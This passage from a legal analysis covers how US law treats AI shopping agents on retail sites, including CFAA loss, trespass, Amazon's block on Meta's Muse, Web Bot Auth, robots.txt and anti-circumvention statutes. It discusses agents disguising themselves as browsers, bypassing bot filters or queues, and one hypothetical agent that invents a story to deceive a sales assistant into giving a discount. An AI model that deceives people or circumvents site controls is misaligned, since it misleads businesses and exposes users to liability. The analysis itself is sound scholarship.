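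McCarthy (2026), in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, objects that a company with a lawyer and an outside investigator "can hit $5,000 by lunchtime". He cites a New Jersey case from March 2026 in which 25 hours of a plaintiff's own time were enough. He also finds the reasoning circular, since a site can create the loss itself by investigating visits that did no harm. The criticism is fair, although Congress did include the cost of responding in the definition of loss. But *Moxie* concerned only what a company must allege to start its case, and proving the same costs at trial can be much harder.

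### Ryanair v. Booking.com

Ryanair, an Irish airline, sued Booking.com and four related companies in Delaware in September 2020. Booking.com sold Ryanair flights without permission through a vendor, Etraveli, which booked them on Ryanair's website. Ryanair had sent cease-and-desist letters and ran a program called Shield to block bots. Etraveli worked roughly as a shopping agent does, taking a customer's order and completing it on someone else's website.

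In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025), Judge William Bryson, sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, held that the CFAA applied because Ryanair's website affected American commerce, even though both parties remaining by the end of the trial were European. Ryanair had sold about five million flights to US customers in 2023.

Bryson had narrowed the case before trial. Ryanair restricted access only to its final payment page, which required an account. That page showed only what the user had typed in, so Booking.com could not have obtained information from it. This ended Ryanair's claim under the provision that Amazon later used against Perplexity, and Ryanair went to trial on its claims of fraud and damage. A shop's checkout page often displays a saved address or card, which would make this defense harder to use.

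In July 2024 the jury found for Ryanair and awarded exactly $5,000. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, considers it impossible that the real harm exactly equaled the statutory minimum, and blames a confusing jury instruction.

Bryson set the verdict aside on January 22, 2025. Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 for the year from March 2022 to February 2023, made up of four costs:

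- $112,000 in customer service salaries. Customers also called about delays and flight changes, and Ryanair could not say how much time its staff had spent on problems that Booking.com's false data caused.
- $49,234 in fees to Navitaire, whose database stores Ryanair's bookings. Navitaire charged the same fee for a flight however the customer had booked it.
- $9,912 for online identity checks, a cost that Ryanair had passed on to the customers.
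- $5,361.67 for hosting Shield.

Only the last of these survived, and only in part. Ryanair's witness did not know what hosting had cost in the first six months. For the rest of the year it came to $109,719.68. About 80% of that went on the part of the website behind the log-in, and Booking.com made 2.8% of all the bookings that came through travel sites. The provable loss was therefore:

$109,719.68 × 0.80 × 0.028 = $2,457.72

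Even if Bryson had let the jury estimate Ryanair's losses for the missing months, the total would have been only about $4,850. Because Ryanair had not shown $5,000 in losses, he also denied its request for a permanent injunction.

Ryanair lost even though the definition of loss was fairly generous. Bryson had told the jury that the cost of a response directed at technological harm could count even if no such harm had occurred. The airline's problem was evidence, and a site that objects to agents is likely to have the same problem. The site has to show what one developer's agent cost it, so it needs to know how many visits came from that agent. Those visits are hard to count if the agent looks like Chrome, so a developer that hides its agent may also make loss harder to prove.

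Ryanair did better on damage. Booking.com had supplied email addresses and card numbers that did not belong to the travelers, and Bryson held that such inaccurate data impairs a database. The statute sets no minimum amount for damage. An agent might cause the same problem if it uses a substitute email address or a one-time card number, but not if it enters its user's own details.

Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Delaware. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025), Ryanair disputes the ruling on losses. Booking.com wants the court to uphold the result on the broader ground that it never violated the CFAA. The Reporters Committee supports Booking.com because journalists also collect data through free accounts. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

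### When an investigation reaches $5,000

A hypothetical shop's engineers and other staff each cost it $100 an hour. After sending a developer a cease-and-desist letter, the shop finds the developer's cloud agent in its customers' accounts. Its staff spend 90 hours on the matter over the next twelve months. The figures in this table are invented.

| Work after the letter | Hours | Cost | Does it count as loss? |
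| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing how the agent got in and which accounts it opened | 16 | $1,600 | Yes |
| Building a block against this agent | 24 | $2,400 | Probably |
| Answering customers who received the wrong item | 12 | $1,200 | Probably not |
| Studying how the agent's price comparisons affect sales | 20 | $2,000 | No |
| Collecting evidence for the shop's lawyers | 18 | $1,800 | Probably not |

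The shop has spent $9,000, but only $4,000 of that, for 40 hours of work, is likely to count. Another 10 hours of tracing or blocking would bring the total to $5,000, which is enough because the statute requires "at least" that amount. At $125 an hour, the original 40 hours would be enough. Under *Power Ventures*, hours from before the letter probably would not count.

If the block works equally against the agents of four developers, a court following Bryson's method would probably assign a quarter of its cost, $600, to this agent. The countable loss would then fall to $2,200, and the shop would need another 28 hours of work on this agent alone to reach the $5,000 threshold. A shop that pays a security company a flat monthly fee may have no countable blocking cost, because it would pay the fee with or without this agent.

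Amazon can probably meet the $5,000 loss threshold, given the staff time it spent on blocking Comet. The threshold is harder to meet for small shops and for any site that sues a single user. If the user is the one who accesses the site, as the Ninth Circuit held for Comet, the site would have to show $5,000 of loss from that user's visits alone.

Small shops probably can't combine their losses either. The CFAA (*18 USC 1030*) lets losses from a related course of conduct against other computers count toward the total in proceedings "brought by the United States only". Prosecutors could therefore add up the losses of twenty shops, but a shop that sues would have to reach $5,000 by itself.

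### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels requires intentional interference that causes harm. The classic examples involve property such as a horse or a carriage, but American courts have applied the tort to servers since the 1990s. The best-known case about bots is *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, which a federal court in California decided in 2000.

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search many auction sites at once. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day to keep its listings current. eBay blocked its IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept accessing the site through proxy servers. By eBay's measurements, Bidder's Edge accounted for up to 1.53% of the requests to eBay's servers and 1.10% of the data they sent out.

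These visits had not crashed or noticeably slowed eBay's servers, but Judge Ronald Whyte granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using capacity that belonged to eBay, however little, and that other companies would do the same if he allowed it. Their combined traffic could slow the site or make it unavailable. The injunction covered only automated queries, so Bidder's Edge could still collect listings by hand.

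In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court made this claim harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. He did not breach any security barrier, and he took anyone who asked off his mailing list. Intel complained that employees lost time reading and discussing the messages and that staff lost time trying to block them.

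The court ruled four to three for Hamidi. It held that the tort requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system's functioning, and that his emails had caused neither. Intel really objected to what the messages said. The court read *eBay* as a case about threatened harm to the system and rejected the idea that unwanted use is enough by itself. It also refused to count the time Intel spent on blocking the emails, because a company could otherwise create its own injury by trying to prevent one. The CFAA does count such costs, so the same 24 hours of work on a block could support a claim under the federal statute but not under California tort law.

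### Whether agents burden a site

One agent that buys one water filter will not meet the *Hamidi* test. It may load somewhat more pages than a person would, or fewer if it goes straight to the product, but the difference won't noticeably affect the shop's servers.

Suppose a shop receives 100 million page requests a day and an agent needs 30 of them to make a purchase. Agents would have to make 50,000 purchases a day to account for 1.5% of requests, the share in *eBay*. Most of these customers would presumably have visited the shop themselves without an agent, so the extra load would be even smaller. Ryanair's claim for the Navitaire fees failed for the same reason, because it would have paid them however its customers booked.

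Agents that watch prices are a more serious burden. If a million users each have an agent check one product every hour, the shop receives 24 million requests a day, few of which replace a visit that a person would have made. But the shop may rent more server capacity to keep its website from slowing down, and it is unclear whether a California court would accept the larger bill as impairment. The shop would have a much better case with records of pages that loaded slowly or failed.

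A site would also need to justify adding up the traffic of many agents. Visits by one developer's agents are the easiest to combine, particularly if they come from the developer's own servers or follow a schedule it designed. If the agents run locally, the developer will argue that each user is making her own visits. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet supports that argument but does not settle the question, because Smith left tort claims open.

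Adding the traffic of unrelated developers is harder to justify, although Whyte did something similar when he considered what would happen if others copied Bidder's Edge. The court in *Register.com v. Verio* accepted the same argument, reasoning that Verio's software could not have brought down Register.com's system by itself, but that competitors would probably write similar programs and overload it. Both rulings were about preliminary injunctions, which are meant to prevent future harm, and neither made a company pay for other companies' traffic.

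The argument that many automated visitors could together overload a site is less speculative for agents than it was in 2000, since millions of people already use them. But the same argument applies to human customers, who would also overload a shop if enough of them came at once, and nobody would call the first thousand trespassers. The site therefore needs evidence that agents load pages differently from its ordinary customers.

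### What each claim can yield

The claims differ in what a site can win as well as in what it must prove.

| Claim | Money | Court orders | Main obstacle for a site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA | Economic losses | Injunction | $5,000 of loss, and proof that the defendant had access |
| CDAFA | Losses, legal fees and, for malicious conduct, punitive damages | Injunction | Proof that the defendant accessed the site or caused the access |
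| Breach of contract | Provable losses, or a fixed sum in the terms | Injunction in some cases | The defendant's agreement to the terms |
| Interference with contract | Losses, and sometimes punitive damages | Injunction | An independent wrong, if either side can end the contract at will |
| Unjust enrichment | The developer's gains | Usually none | Pre-emption, and tracing the gains to the site |
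| Trespass to chattels | The cost of the impairment | Injunction | Impairment of the system, or a threat of it |

California's CDAFA has no $5,000 minimum, so a shop with $2,200 of countable costs could still sue under it. But this helps only if a court regards the developer as the visitor.

A site can avoid having to calculate its losses by writing a fixed sum into its terms. MySpace's terms set a charge of $50 for each unsolicited commercial message, and in 2007 a federal court in Los Angeles enforced the charge against a company that had sent such messages to its users. Ticketmaster's terms have set a price of 25 cents for each page request beyond the first 1,000 in 24 hours, a limit that an agent buying one pair of tickets is unlikely to reach.

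Such a sum has to be a reasonable estimate of harm. California courts are stricter with consumer contracts, where a site could justify the charge only if its actual loss would be very hard to calculate. A $50 charge for an agent's visit would look like a penalty, especially if the agent bought something and the shop made money on the sale.

Claims for the developer's profits are hard to prove. Ryanair cited its own profit of about $10 per passenger to show what Booking.com had gained from the payment page. Bryson replied that this figure did not show Booking.com's gains. Booking.com's manager had testified that the company lost money on every Ryanair flight it sold. Moxie had evidence that one recruit chose the rival company after seeing the copied sales figures, but he resigned before the season began. The Tenth Circuit found no adequate proof that the copying had produced profits.

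Moxie could still seek a reasonable royalty and an injunction under trade secret law, but a shop that shows its prices to everyone can't claim they are secret. The shop would also struggle to claim a share of a shopping agent developer's profits, because users pay a subscription for an agent that works across the web, and it is hard to say how much of the fee comes from one shop.

A court can also order a developer to delete data. hiQ's agreed judgment required it to destroy the LinkedIn data it had collected, along with software that used the data. Deletion can hurt a scraping company more than paying damages. It would matter less to a developer whose agent reads a page, places an order and keeps the receipt, unless the developer also stored screenshots or built a product catalog from them.

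### Lost advertising and lost personalization

A shop may worry more about losing customers' attention than about the load on its servers. If it earns a hypothetical 40 cents in advertising from each human visit and 10,000 customers a day send an agent instead, it could lose up to $4,000 a day. It also loses chances to recommend other products, and its records of what customers look at become less useful.

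This money is difficult to recover because, under the CFAA, lost revenue counts only if service was interrupted, and the shop's website worked normally throughout. In 2024 a federal court in San Francisco dismissed X's claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports criticizing the platform. As McCarthy recounts, the court held that X's loss of advertising revenue after the reports did not result from harm to its computers.

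In a contract claim, the shop can recover for more than technological harm, but it must prove its losses with reasonable certainty. Lost advertising revenue is hard to prove because some customers would not have visited without the agent, and others would have ignored or blocked the advertisements. The shop may also have been paid for advertisements that only the agent's browser loaded, in which case the loss falls first on the advertiser. Customers who accept a shop's terms also do not normally promise to look at its advertisements.

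Lost personalization is even harder to value in dollars. A shop could argue that an agent's clicks corrupt its picture of the customer, citing Bryson's ruling that inaccurate data counts as damage, but in that case Booking.com had supplied details that were wrong. A record that someone's account viewed six water filters is correct even if software did the viewing, and the shop's mistake would be in what it concluded about the customer's tastes.

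Sites mostly want agents to stop, however, and they can win an injunction without proving a large loss. Harm that is hard to calculate can even support an injunction, because money would not repair it. eBay won its injunction over crawling that made up less than 2% of its traffic. After the appeal in *Power Ventures*, the trial court awarded Facebook only $79,640.50, but it also permanently barred Power from the site. In the same decision, the court treated a CFAA violation as enough to show irreparable harm, and Smith wrote that this might be correct.

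A site has to show that the harm is real. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of lost goodwill weak, and under the CFAA a site can't get an injunction without proving the required $5,000 in losses. A contract claim doesn't have that threshold. To support a contract claim, a shop could compare advertising income from customers who use agents with income from similar customers who don't, or keep records of returns and complaints after agents ordered the wrong item.

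## Identification and blocking: telling agents from people, and laws against bypassing barriers

On September 20, 2026, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear Amazon's case against Perplexity, Amazon began blocking another company's agent from its store without seeking a court order. An American shop may generally refuse to serve software, so it can block an agent without proving unauthorized access, an agreement or a loss. But the shop has to recognize the agent first, and if the agent gets past the block, the laws against bypassing barriers help the shop less than their wording suggests.

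### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, an AI agent that had launched less than two weeks earlier. Users who sent it to Amazon saw a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use," with a reminder that customers had agreed to those terms. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

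The pop-up may help Amazon in a later lawsuit, because a customer who has seen it could not say in court that she had never read Amazon's rules on agents. But the pop-up objects only to the agent, so it doesn't clearly withdraw her own permission to shop.

According to several news reports that Constantin collects, Amazon objects to Muse's failure to identify itself and its apparent storage of customers' credentials. Amazon also says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse scrapes account data, and that agents bypass personalized pages and so show customers products that don't reflect their history. An Amazon spokesperson said that such apps should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The comparison to travel agencies is awkward because Southwest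 and Ryanair both went to court over agencies that sold their tickets without permission.

Meta did not respond to the three news outlets that asked about the block, but it had already addressed Muse's handling of credentials at launch. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, and a separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. Meta's assurance that Muse cannot see users' passwords is compatible with Amazon's claim that Muse stores them. The companies disagree about whether a third party should hold passwords at all, and a shop that has to deal with hijacked accounts has a legitimate interest in that question. The announcement did not explain why Muse doesn't identify itself to websites.

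Amazon also has money at stake. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) cites a Forbes report that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue. It adds that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. On October 15, a user of Elon Musk's agent Grok Bot posted a screenshot of the same warning, according to DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026). Musk suggested sending the agent to other websites, where it could find lower prices.

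### Why agents are hard to recognize

A robots.txt file sets rules for automated visitors by name, but Meta's Muse did not provide a name that Amazon could list. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, gives this as one reason Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead.

In *How Agents Show Up*, Tom Loosemore (2026) describes testing Muse over three days in early October on his website, which tells people when their bins will be emptied. Muse's browser sent no name or signature, and the website could not recognize it until later in the visit. When he let Muse choose how to get the information, it skipped the browser and used the website's API, an interface for software. It gave its name there, as the API's instructions ask agents to do. Loosemore calls this "quick and dirty research" because he used a single Muse account, but it suggests that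 a site can learn more about agents by offering them an API that asks for their names than by examining their browsers.

A site that checks visitors only at checkout would miss most of what agents do. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests in one month of traffic. Most of these requests went to product and search pages rather than checkout. Hacking law also protects those pages least, because anyone can open them.

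A site can also block agents it wants to admit. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that some websites mistake agents for scrapers. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, Walmart is working with Meta and others on a standard for agents, yet human-verification prompts on its own website have stopped agents.

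### How an agent can prove who runs it

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets the developer of an agent sign the agent's requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. The signature works like a seal that only one company can make and anyone can check:

1. The developer creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
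2. When the agent requests a page, the developer's software lists what the signature will cover. The list includes the shop's domain name, the location of the directory, the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, and a tag that shows its purpose.
3. The software computes the signature from this list and the private key, and adds it to the request in three extra headers.
4. The shop, or a security company that works for it, reads the location of the directory and fetches the public key.
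5. The shop's software checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid and has not expired, the request came from someone who holds the private key, and the shop can decide whether to admit the agent.

Since the signature covers the shop's domain name, nobody can copy it from a visit to one shop and use it at another. The expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse it at the same shop. When the programmer Simon Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, the signature was valid for one hour. It also covered the particular page and contained a random value that lets a site detect when someone sends the same signature twice.

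The user-agent string in that request was an ordinary Chrome string. Such a request would break Amazon's current terms, which require the string to include the word "Agent" and the agent's name, even though the request's signature is much harder to fake than a name. A site that wants agents to identify themselves would do better to accept either a signature or a name in the string.

Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. Its first signed agents were ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. CHEQ, which sells protection against bots, reports that Shopify and Google followed in May and June 2026. Shopify lets signed agents make more requests and take certain actions. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the protocol in September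 2026, but specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* notes that it is still a draft.

Meta seems to have started signing its agent's requests after Amazon's block. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of the security company DataDome had seen signatures on some of Muse's requests since around October 12. Meta had not announced this, and its public documentation did not mention the protocol. Segura still saw relatively few signed requests, so a site can't treat a missing signature as evidence that a visitor isn't Muse.

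### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature identifies the holder of a key. Prosopo (2026), another company that sells bot protection, notes that a verified agent may still scrape a catalog, serve a user with bad intentions or have its credentials stolen. The shop also can't tell from the signature whether the customer asked for this purchase or the agent misunderstood her. It would need proof of the customer's instructions, which Web Bot Auth doesn't provide.

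Signing suits cloud agents better than local ones because a cloud agent's private key can stay on the developer's servers. If the developer of a browser like Comet put a shared key on every customer's computer, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign other software's requests. The developer could instead have its servers sign each request and send the signature to the browser, but the servers would then be more closely involved in every visit.

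A site could cite the developer's signature in court as evidence that the developer controls the agent, a question the Ninth Circuit left open. The signature wouldn't change who sends the request, though, and the court saw Comet's user as the visitor because only her browser contacted Amazon. For a cloud agent, the signature would confirm that the developer's systems took part. Signed visits are also easier to count, which would solve part of the problem Ryanair had in proving its losses.

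On the other hand, a developer that signs is harder to accuse of disguising its agent, and disguise may be the extra wrong that a site needs to win a claim for interference with contract. The law therefore gives developers reasons both for and against identifying their agents. For most developers, the commercial effect probably matters more, and that depends on whether sites use signatures mainly to let agents in or, as Amazon might, to keep them out.

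### How far bots obey robots.txt

A site can use its robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away without having to recognize them. Digiday reported in August 2025 that Amazon had added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others to its file, after earlier additions targeting Anthropic, Perplexity and Google's agent Project Mariner. In November, Modern Retail (2025) reported two more additions, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when a user asks ChatGPT a question. But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that bots can ignore these requests because they are not legally binding.

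The best study of compliance with robots.txt is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* by Kim and colleagues (2025). They changed the robots.txt instructions on their own institution's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Because the study covered only bots that identified themselves, it may overstate compliance across automated traffic as a whole. The websites also all belonged to one institution, and bots might treat a large shop's website differently.

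TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has an interest in showing that the file doesn't work. Its figures are consistent with most requests complying, although site owners care more about bots that request pages the file disallows.

Those figures mostly cover crawlers. The studies that Fayolle and colleagues reviewed suggest that the evidence is less favorable to sites for software that fetches a page at a user's request. In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files forbade all bots, then asked Perplexity and ChatGPT about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers, while ChatGPT's fetcher read the file and stopped. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account and argued that an assistant acting on a user's request is not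 a crawler.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Perplexity's position. In December 2025 it changed its documentation to state that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because users initiate its visits. Google has a similar policy for fetchers that users trigger. This is a reasonable reading of the robots.txt standard, which addresses crawlers and describes its rules as requests. If a customer may open a page herself, it is not obvious that a file meant for crawlers should stop her from using software to open it. But under this reading, whether a developer's crawlers have obeyed robots.txt is weak evidence of how its agents will behave.

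### When bypassing a barrier breaks copyright law

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting, bypassing, removing or otherwise getting around the measure without the copyright owner's authority.

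Under the statute, a measure "effectively" controls access if in ordinary operation it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. The measure does not have to be hard to defeat. The simplest example is a password that a publisher requires before showing an article. A website's barrier must therefore require something of the visitor and operate with the authority of whoever owns the copyright in the work behind it.

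A CAPTCHA can meet the first requirement. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the case about software for ticket brokers, the court found that Ticketmaster would probably win under section 1201 because users had to solve a CAPTCHA to reach its copyrighted ticket pages. Robots.txt does not meet the requirement. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York rejected a publisher's claim in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's crawlers had circumvented its robots.txt files. He compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which anyone can walk past without doing anything to it.

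Filters that stop only bots fall between the two. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer cartridge case, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a lock on the back door of a house doesn't control access if the front door has no lock. A scraper can argue that a public web page is like that house because any person with a browser can read it. The site can answer that the page has only one entrance, where the filter turns away machines. The site seems to have the better argument when the filter checks every visitor, but its argument is weaker if the same page is available elsewhere without a filter.

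Section 1201 is attractive to sites because they need not prove $5,000 of loss. A site must have suffered some injury, but it can then ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each of 10,000 page requests as a separate act, the minimum award would be $2 million. Circumvention can also be a crime if it is willful and for profit.

### Whose barrier and whose works

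Judges ruled on four attempts to use section 1201 against scraping for AI or search between December 2025 and October 2026:

| Case | Main barrier | Author of the works behind it | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, December 2025 | The publisher's robots.txt | The publisher | Claim fails |
| *Google v. SerpApi*, July 2026 | Google's anti-scraping system | Largely other websites | Claim fails for now; Google may amend it |
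| *Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity*, July 31, 2026 | Google's anti-scraping system | Reddit's users | Most of the case continues |
| YouTube creators' case against ByteDance, October 2026 | YouTube's protections | The creators who sued | Case continues |

Google accused SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, of bypassing a system called SearchGuard. A search results page consists largely of other people's text and pictures. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, the judge in California dismissed the complaint because Google had not plausibly alleged that its system operated with the authority of the people who own that material. A website owner can let Google index her pages so that people find them without authorizing Google to decide which machines may read the results. Google could try to fix the complaint by pointing to agreements with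 particular owners or to its own works on the page.

Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies over much of the same scraping. It alleged that they had bypassed Google's barrier to take Reddit posts from Google's results pages instead of from Reddit itself. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge largely declined to dismiss the case. The judge rejected Reddit's state-law claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, so the surviving claims were mainly about circumvention.

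Two federal judges reached different results within a few weeks about the same defendant and much the same barrier. Reddit may be better placed on authority, since it licenses posts to Google and could say that Google's system protects them with its consent. But Reddit's users wrote the posts and keep the copyright, and it is not obvious that a nonexclusive licensee's consent counts as the owner's. Both rulings came before the parties had presented evidence, and neither binds other courts. An appeals court may have to decide how directly an owner must authorize a barrier.

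The ByteDance case avoids this difficulty. YouTube creators accuse TikTok's owner of scraping millions of videos to train AI products that make video. The judge found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. YouTube, which built the barrier, is not a plaintiff, but the creators own their videos and chose to publish them there, so it is easy to see the barrier as working on their behalf. The plaintiffs here fit the statute better than those in the other two cases about technical systems.

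### Why section 1201 fits shopping agents badly

A scraper copies articles or videos to obtain the copyrighted work, while a shopping agent buying a water filter needs the product page only to find the price and the buy button. Copyright doesn't protect the price, and placing an order doesn't infringe it. A shop could point to its own photographs, text and design on the page, but it would be using a law about access to works to control who may buy goods.

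American appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201 requires some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a manufacturer of garage door openers sued a rival under section 1201 for selling a compatible remote control. The Federal Circuit required such a connection and ruled for the rival, because customers could lawfully run the software in openers they owned. Under that approach, a customer who sends an agent through a barrier to buy something would have a strong defense.

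The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement of a link to copyright infringement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the closest precedent for agents. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard, which made the game, banned bots in its terms and used software called Warden to detect and disconnect them. The court held that breaking the ban on bots did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. But it held MDY liable under section 1201 because Glider got past Warden to reach the game's copyrighted scenes and sounds as players experience them live.

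Glider and a shopping agent both do for the user what she could do by hand, on a service whose operator doesn't want bots. But Warden controls access to a game world that Blizzard created and owns, while many of the photographs and descriptions in an online store belong to manufacturers or independent sellers, and the reviews belong to customers. This raises the same question of authority on which Google lost. A shop that makes and photographs its own products would have a better claim than Amazon.

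Federal courts have disagreed about whether logging in with a password issued to someone else counts as circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a court in New York held that it does not, because entering a valid password is what the barrier requires. A court in California took a different view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). An agent is in a better position than the defendants in either case because its user gave it her own password so that it could act for her. Any violation is more likely to come from defeating a bot filter or a CAPTCHA than from logging in.

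Section 1201 does help sites in one way, because it separately forbids selling or providing a technology, or part of one, that mainly serves to circumvent. This rule applies to the supplier, so a site could use it even if a court treats the customer as the visitor, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet. Glider's maker lost under this rule. A general browser or shopping agent would be hard to condemn as a whole because it has many other uses, but a component built to defeat a particular shop's filter might qualify. Amazon says that Perplexity released such an update the day after Amazon put up its barrier in August 2025. Amazon's original complaint nevertheless relied only on the two hacking statutes, perhaps because a copyright theory is weak when the site is a store.

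### The law written against automated buying

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, comes closest among US statutes to regulating purchases by software. It forbids anyone to circumvent a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchasing limits or to protect the order in which customers may buy. It also forbids people to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the violation, could control it, or knew or should have known about it.

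The act covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. Despite the act's name, its prohibition doesn't mention bots. Congress banned evading rules, not automation itself. A person who evades a ticket limit by hand can therefore violate the act, while software that buys two tickets within the limit without bypassing any control does not.

Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce the act, so ticket sellers can't sue under it. The FTC announced its first three cases in January 2021, more than four years after the act became law. It alleged that ticket brokers in New York had used automated software, hidden IP addresses and hundreds of fictitious accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The settlements set civil penalties of more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million, about 12%, because they could not afford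 the full amount.

The next cases came in 2025, after President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the act rigorously. In August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. It alleged that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy 379,776 tickets in about 14 months, at a cost of nearly $57 million, and had resold some for about $64 million. The company allegedly bought 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a limit of six per customer. Key Investment Group had already sued the FTC, arguing that it didn't use bots and that the act therefore didn't apply. This defense is weak given the wording of the prohibition, although the company can point to the act's name and history.

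In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. They accused Ticketmaster of knowingly letting brokers exceed its ticket limits, then profiting when the brokers resold the tickets on its website. According to the complaint, five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Ticketmaster denies wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, it had a financial reason not to enforce its own limits.

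Five cases in the nine years to the end of 2025 are very few for a practice on the scale the FTC describes. The low number isn't evidence that the act has deterred brokers, and the size of the later cases suggests that it hasn't. It does show how much a specific prohibition depends on the agency that enforces it. All the defendants were large businesses accused of breaking or exploiting purchasing limits, so the cases offer little guidance on how the act applies to a customer using an ordinary AI agent.

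The act's wording could still cover such a customer. Suppose she asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, below the limit of six. If the agent gets past a control that keeps customers in a queue, it has bypassed a measure that protects the order of purchase. Her wanting the tickets for herself makes no difference, because the act does not require an intention to resell. As with the hacking statutes, a court would have to decide whether she or the developer did the bypassing. The FTC is unlikely to pursue her, but a developer that advertised an agent for getting to the front of queues would be an obvious target.

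For ordinary shops, the act is mainly evidence that Congress has not applied similar rules to online retail in general. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a Stopping Grinch Bots Act that would do so, aiming to stop resellers from buying up popular toys and game consoles before Christmas. None of the versions introduced between 2018 and 2023 became law. Such a law would have helped a shop that limits purchases to one console per customer more than a shop that simply prefers human visitors.

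### Bots that hide what they are

Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to communicate with a person online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The legislature was concerned about fake accounts that promote products and candidates.

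An agent that sends a Chrome user-agent string may mislead a shop about what it is, but it hardly deceives the shop about the content of the order. The order is genuine, and the user will pay for it. It is also doubtful whether sending requests to a server counts as communicating with a person, although the law's definition of a person includes companies. The law would more plausibly cover a chat with a human sales assistant. If an agent pretended to be a customer who had found a lower price elsewhere, in order to get a discount, it would be deceiving the assistant about the content of its message to bring about a sale. It would then be hard to establish whether the developer or the user intended the deception, particularly if the model had made up the story by itself.

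A site can fill most of this gap by contract, as Amazon has done by requiring agents to answer truthfully when asked whether they are computers. The statute would add something only if the site could prove a violation, which could then serve as the independent wrong that a claim for interference with contract may need. An agent that merely fails to announce itself while shopping probably doesn't violate the statute.

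## How British and European law treat the same conduct

OpenAI's Dots are now available in Britain and the European Economic Area, so sites there will have to decide whether to admit them. These sites' legal position differs from that of American sites. Britain's hacking statute is broader than the CFAA in some ways, but a site can't sue under it. The EU's minimum rules on hacking barely apply to a visitor who logs in with a valid password, but the EU also has a database law with no American counterpart.

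### What the British offense requires

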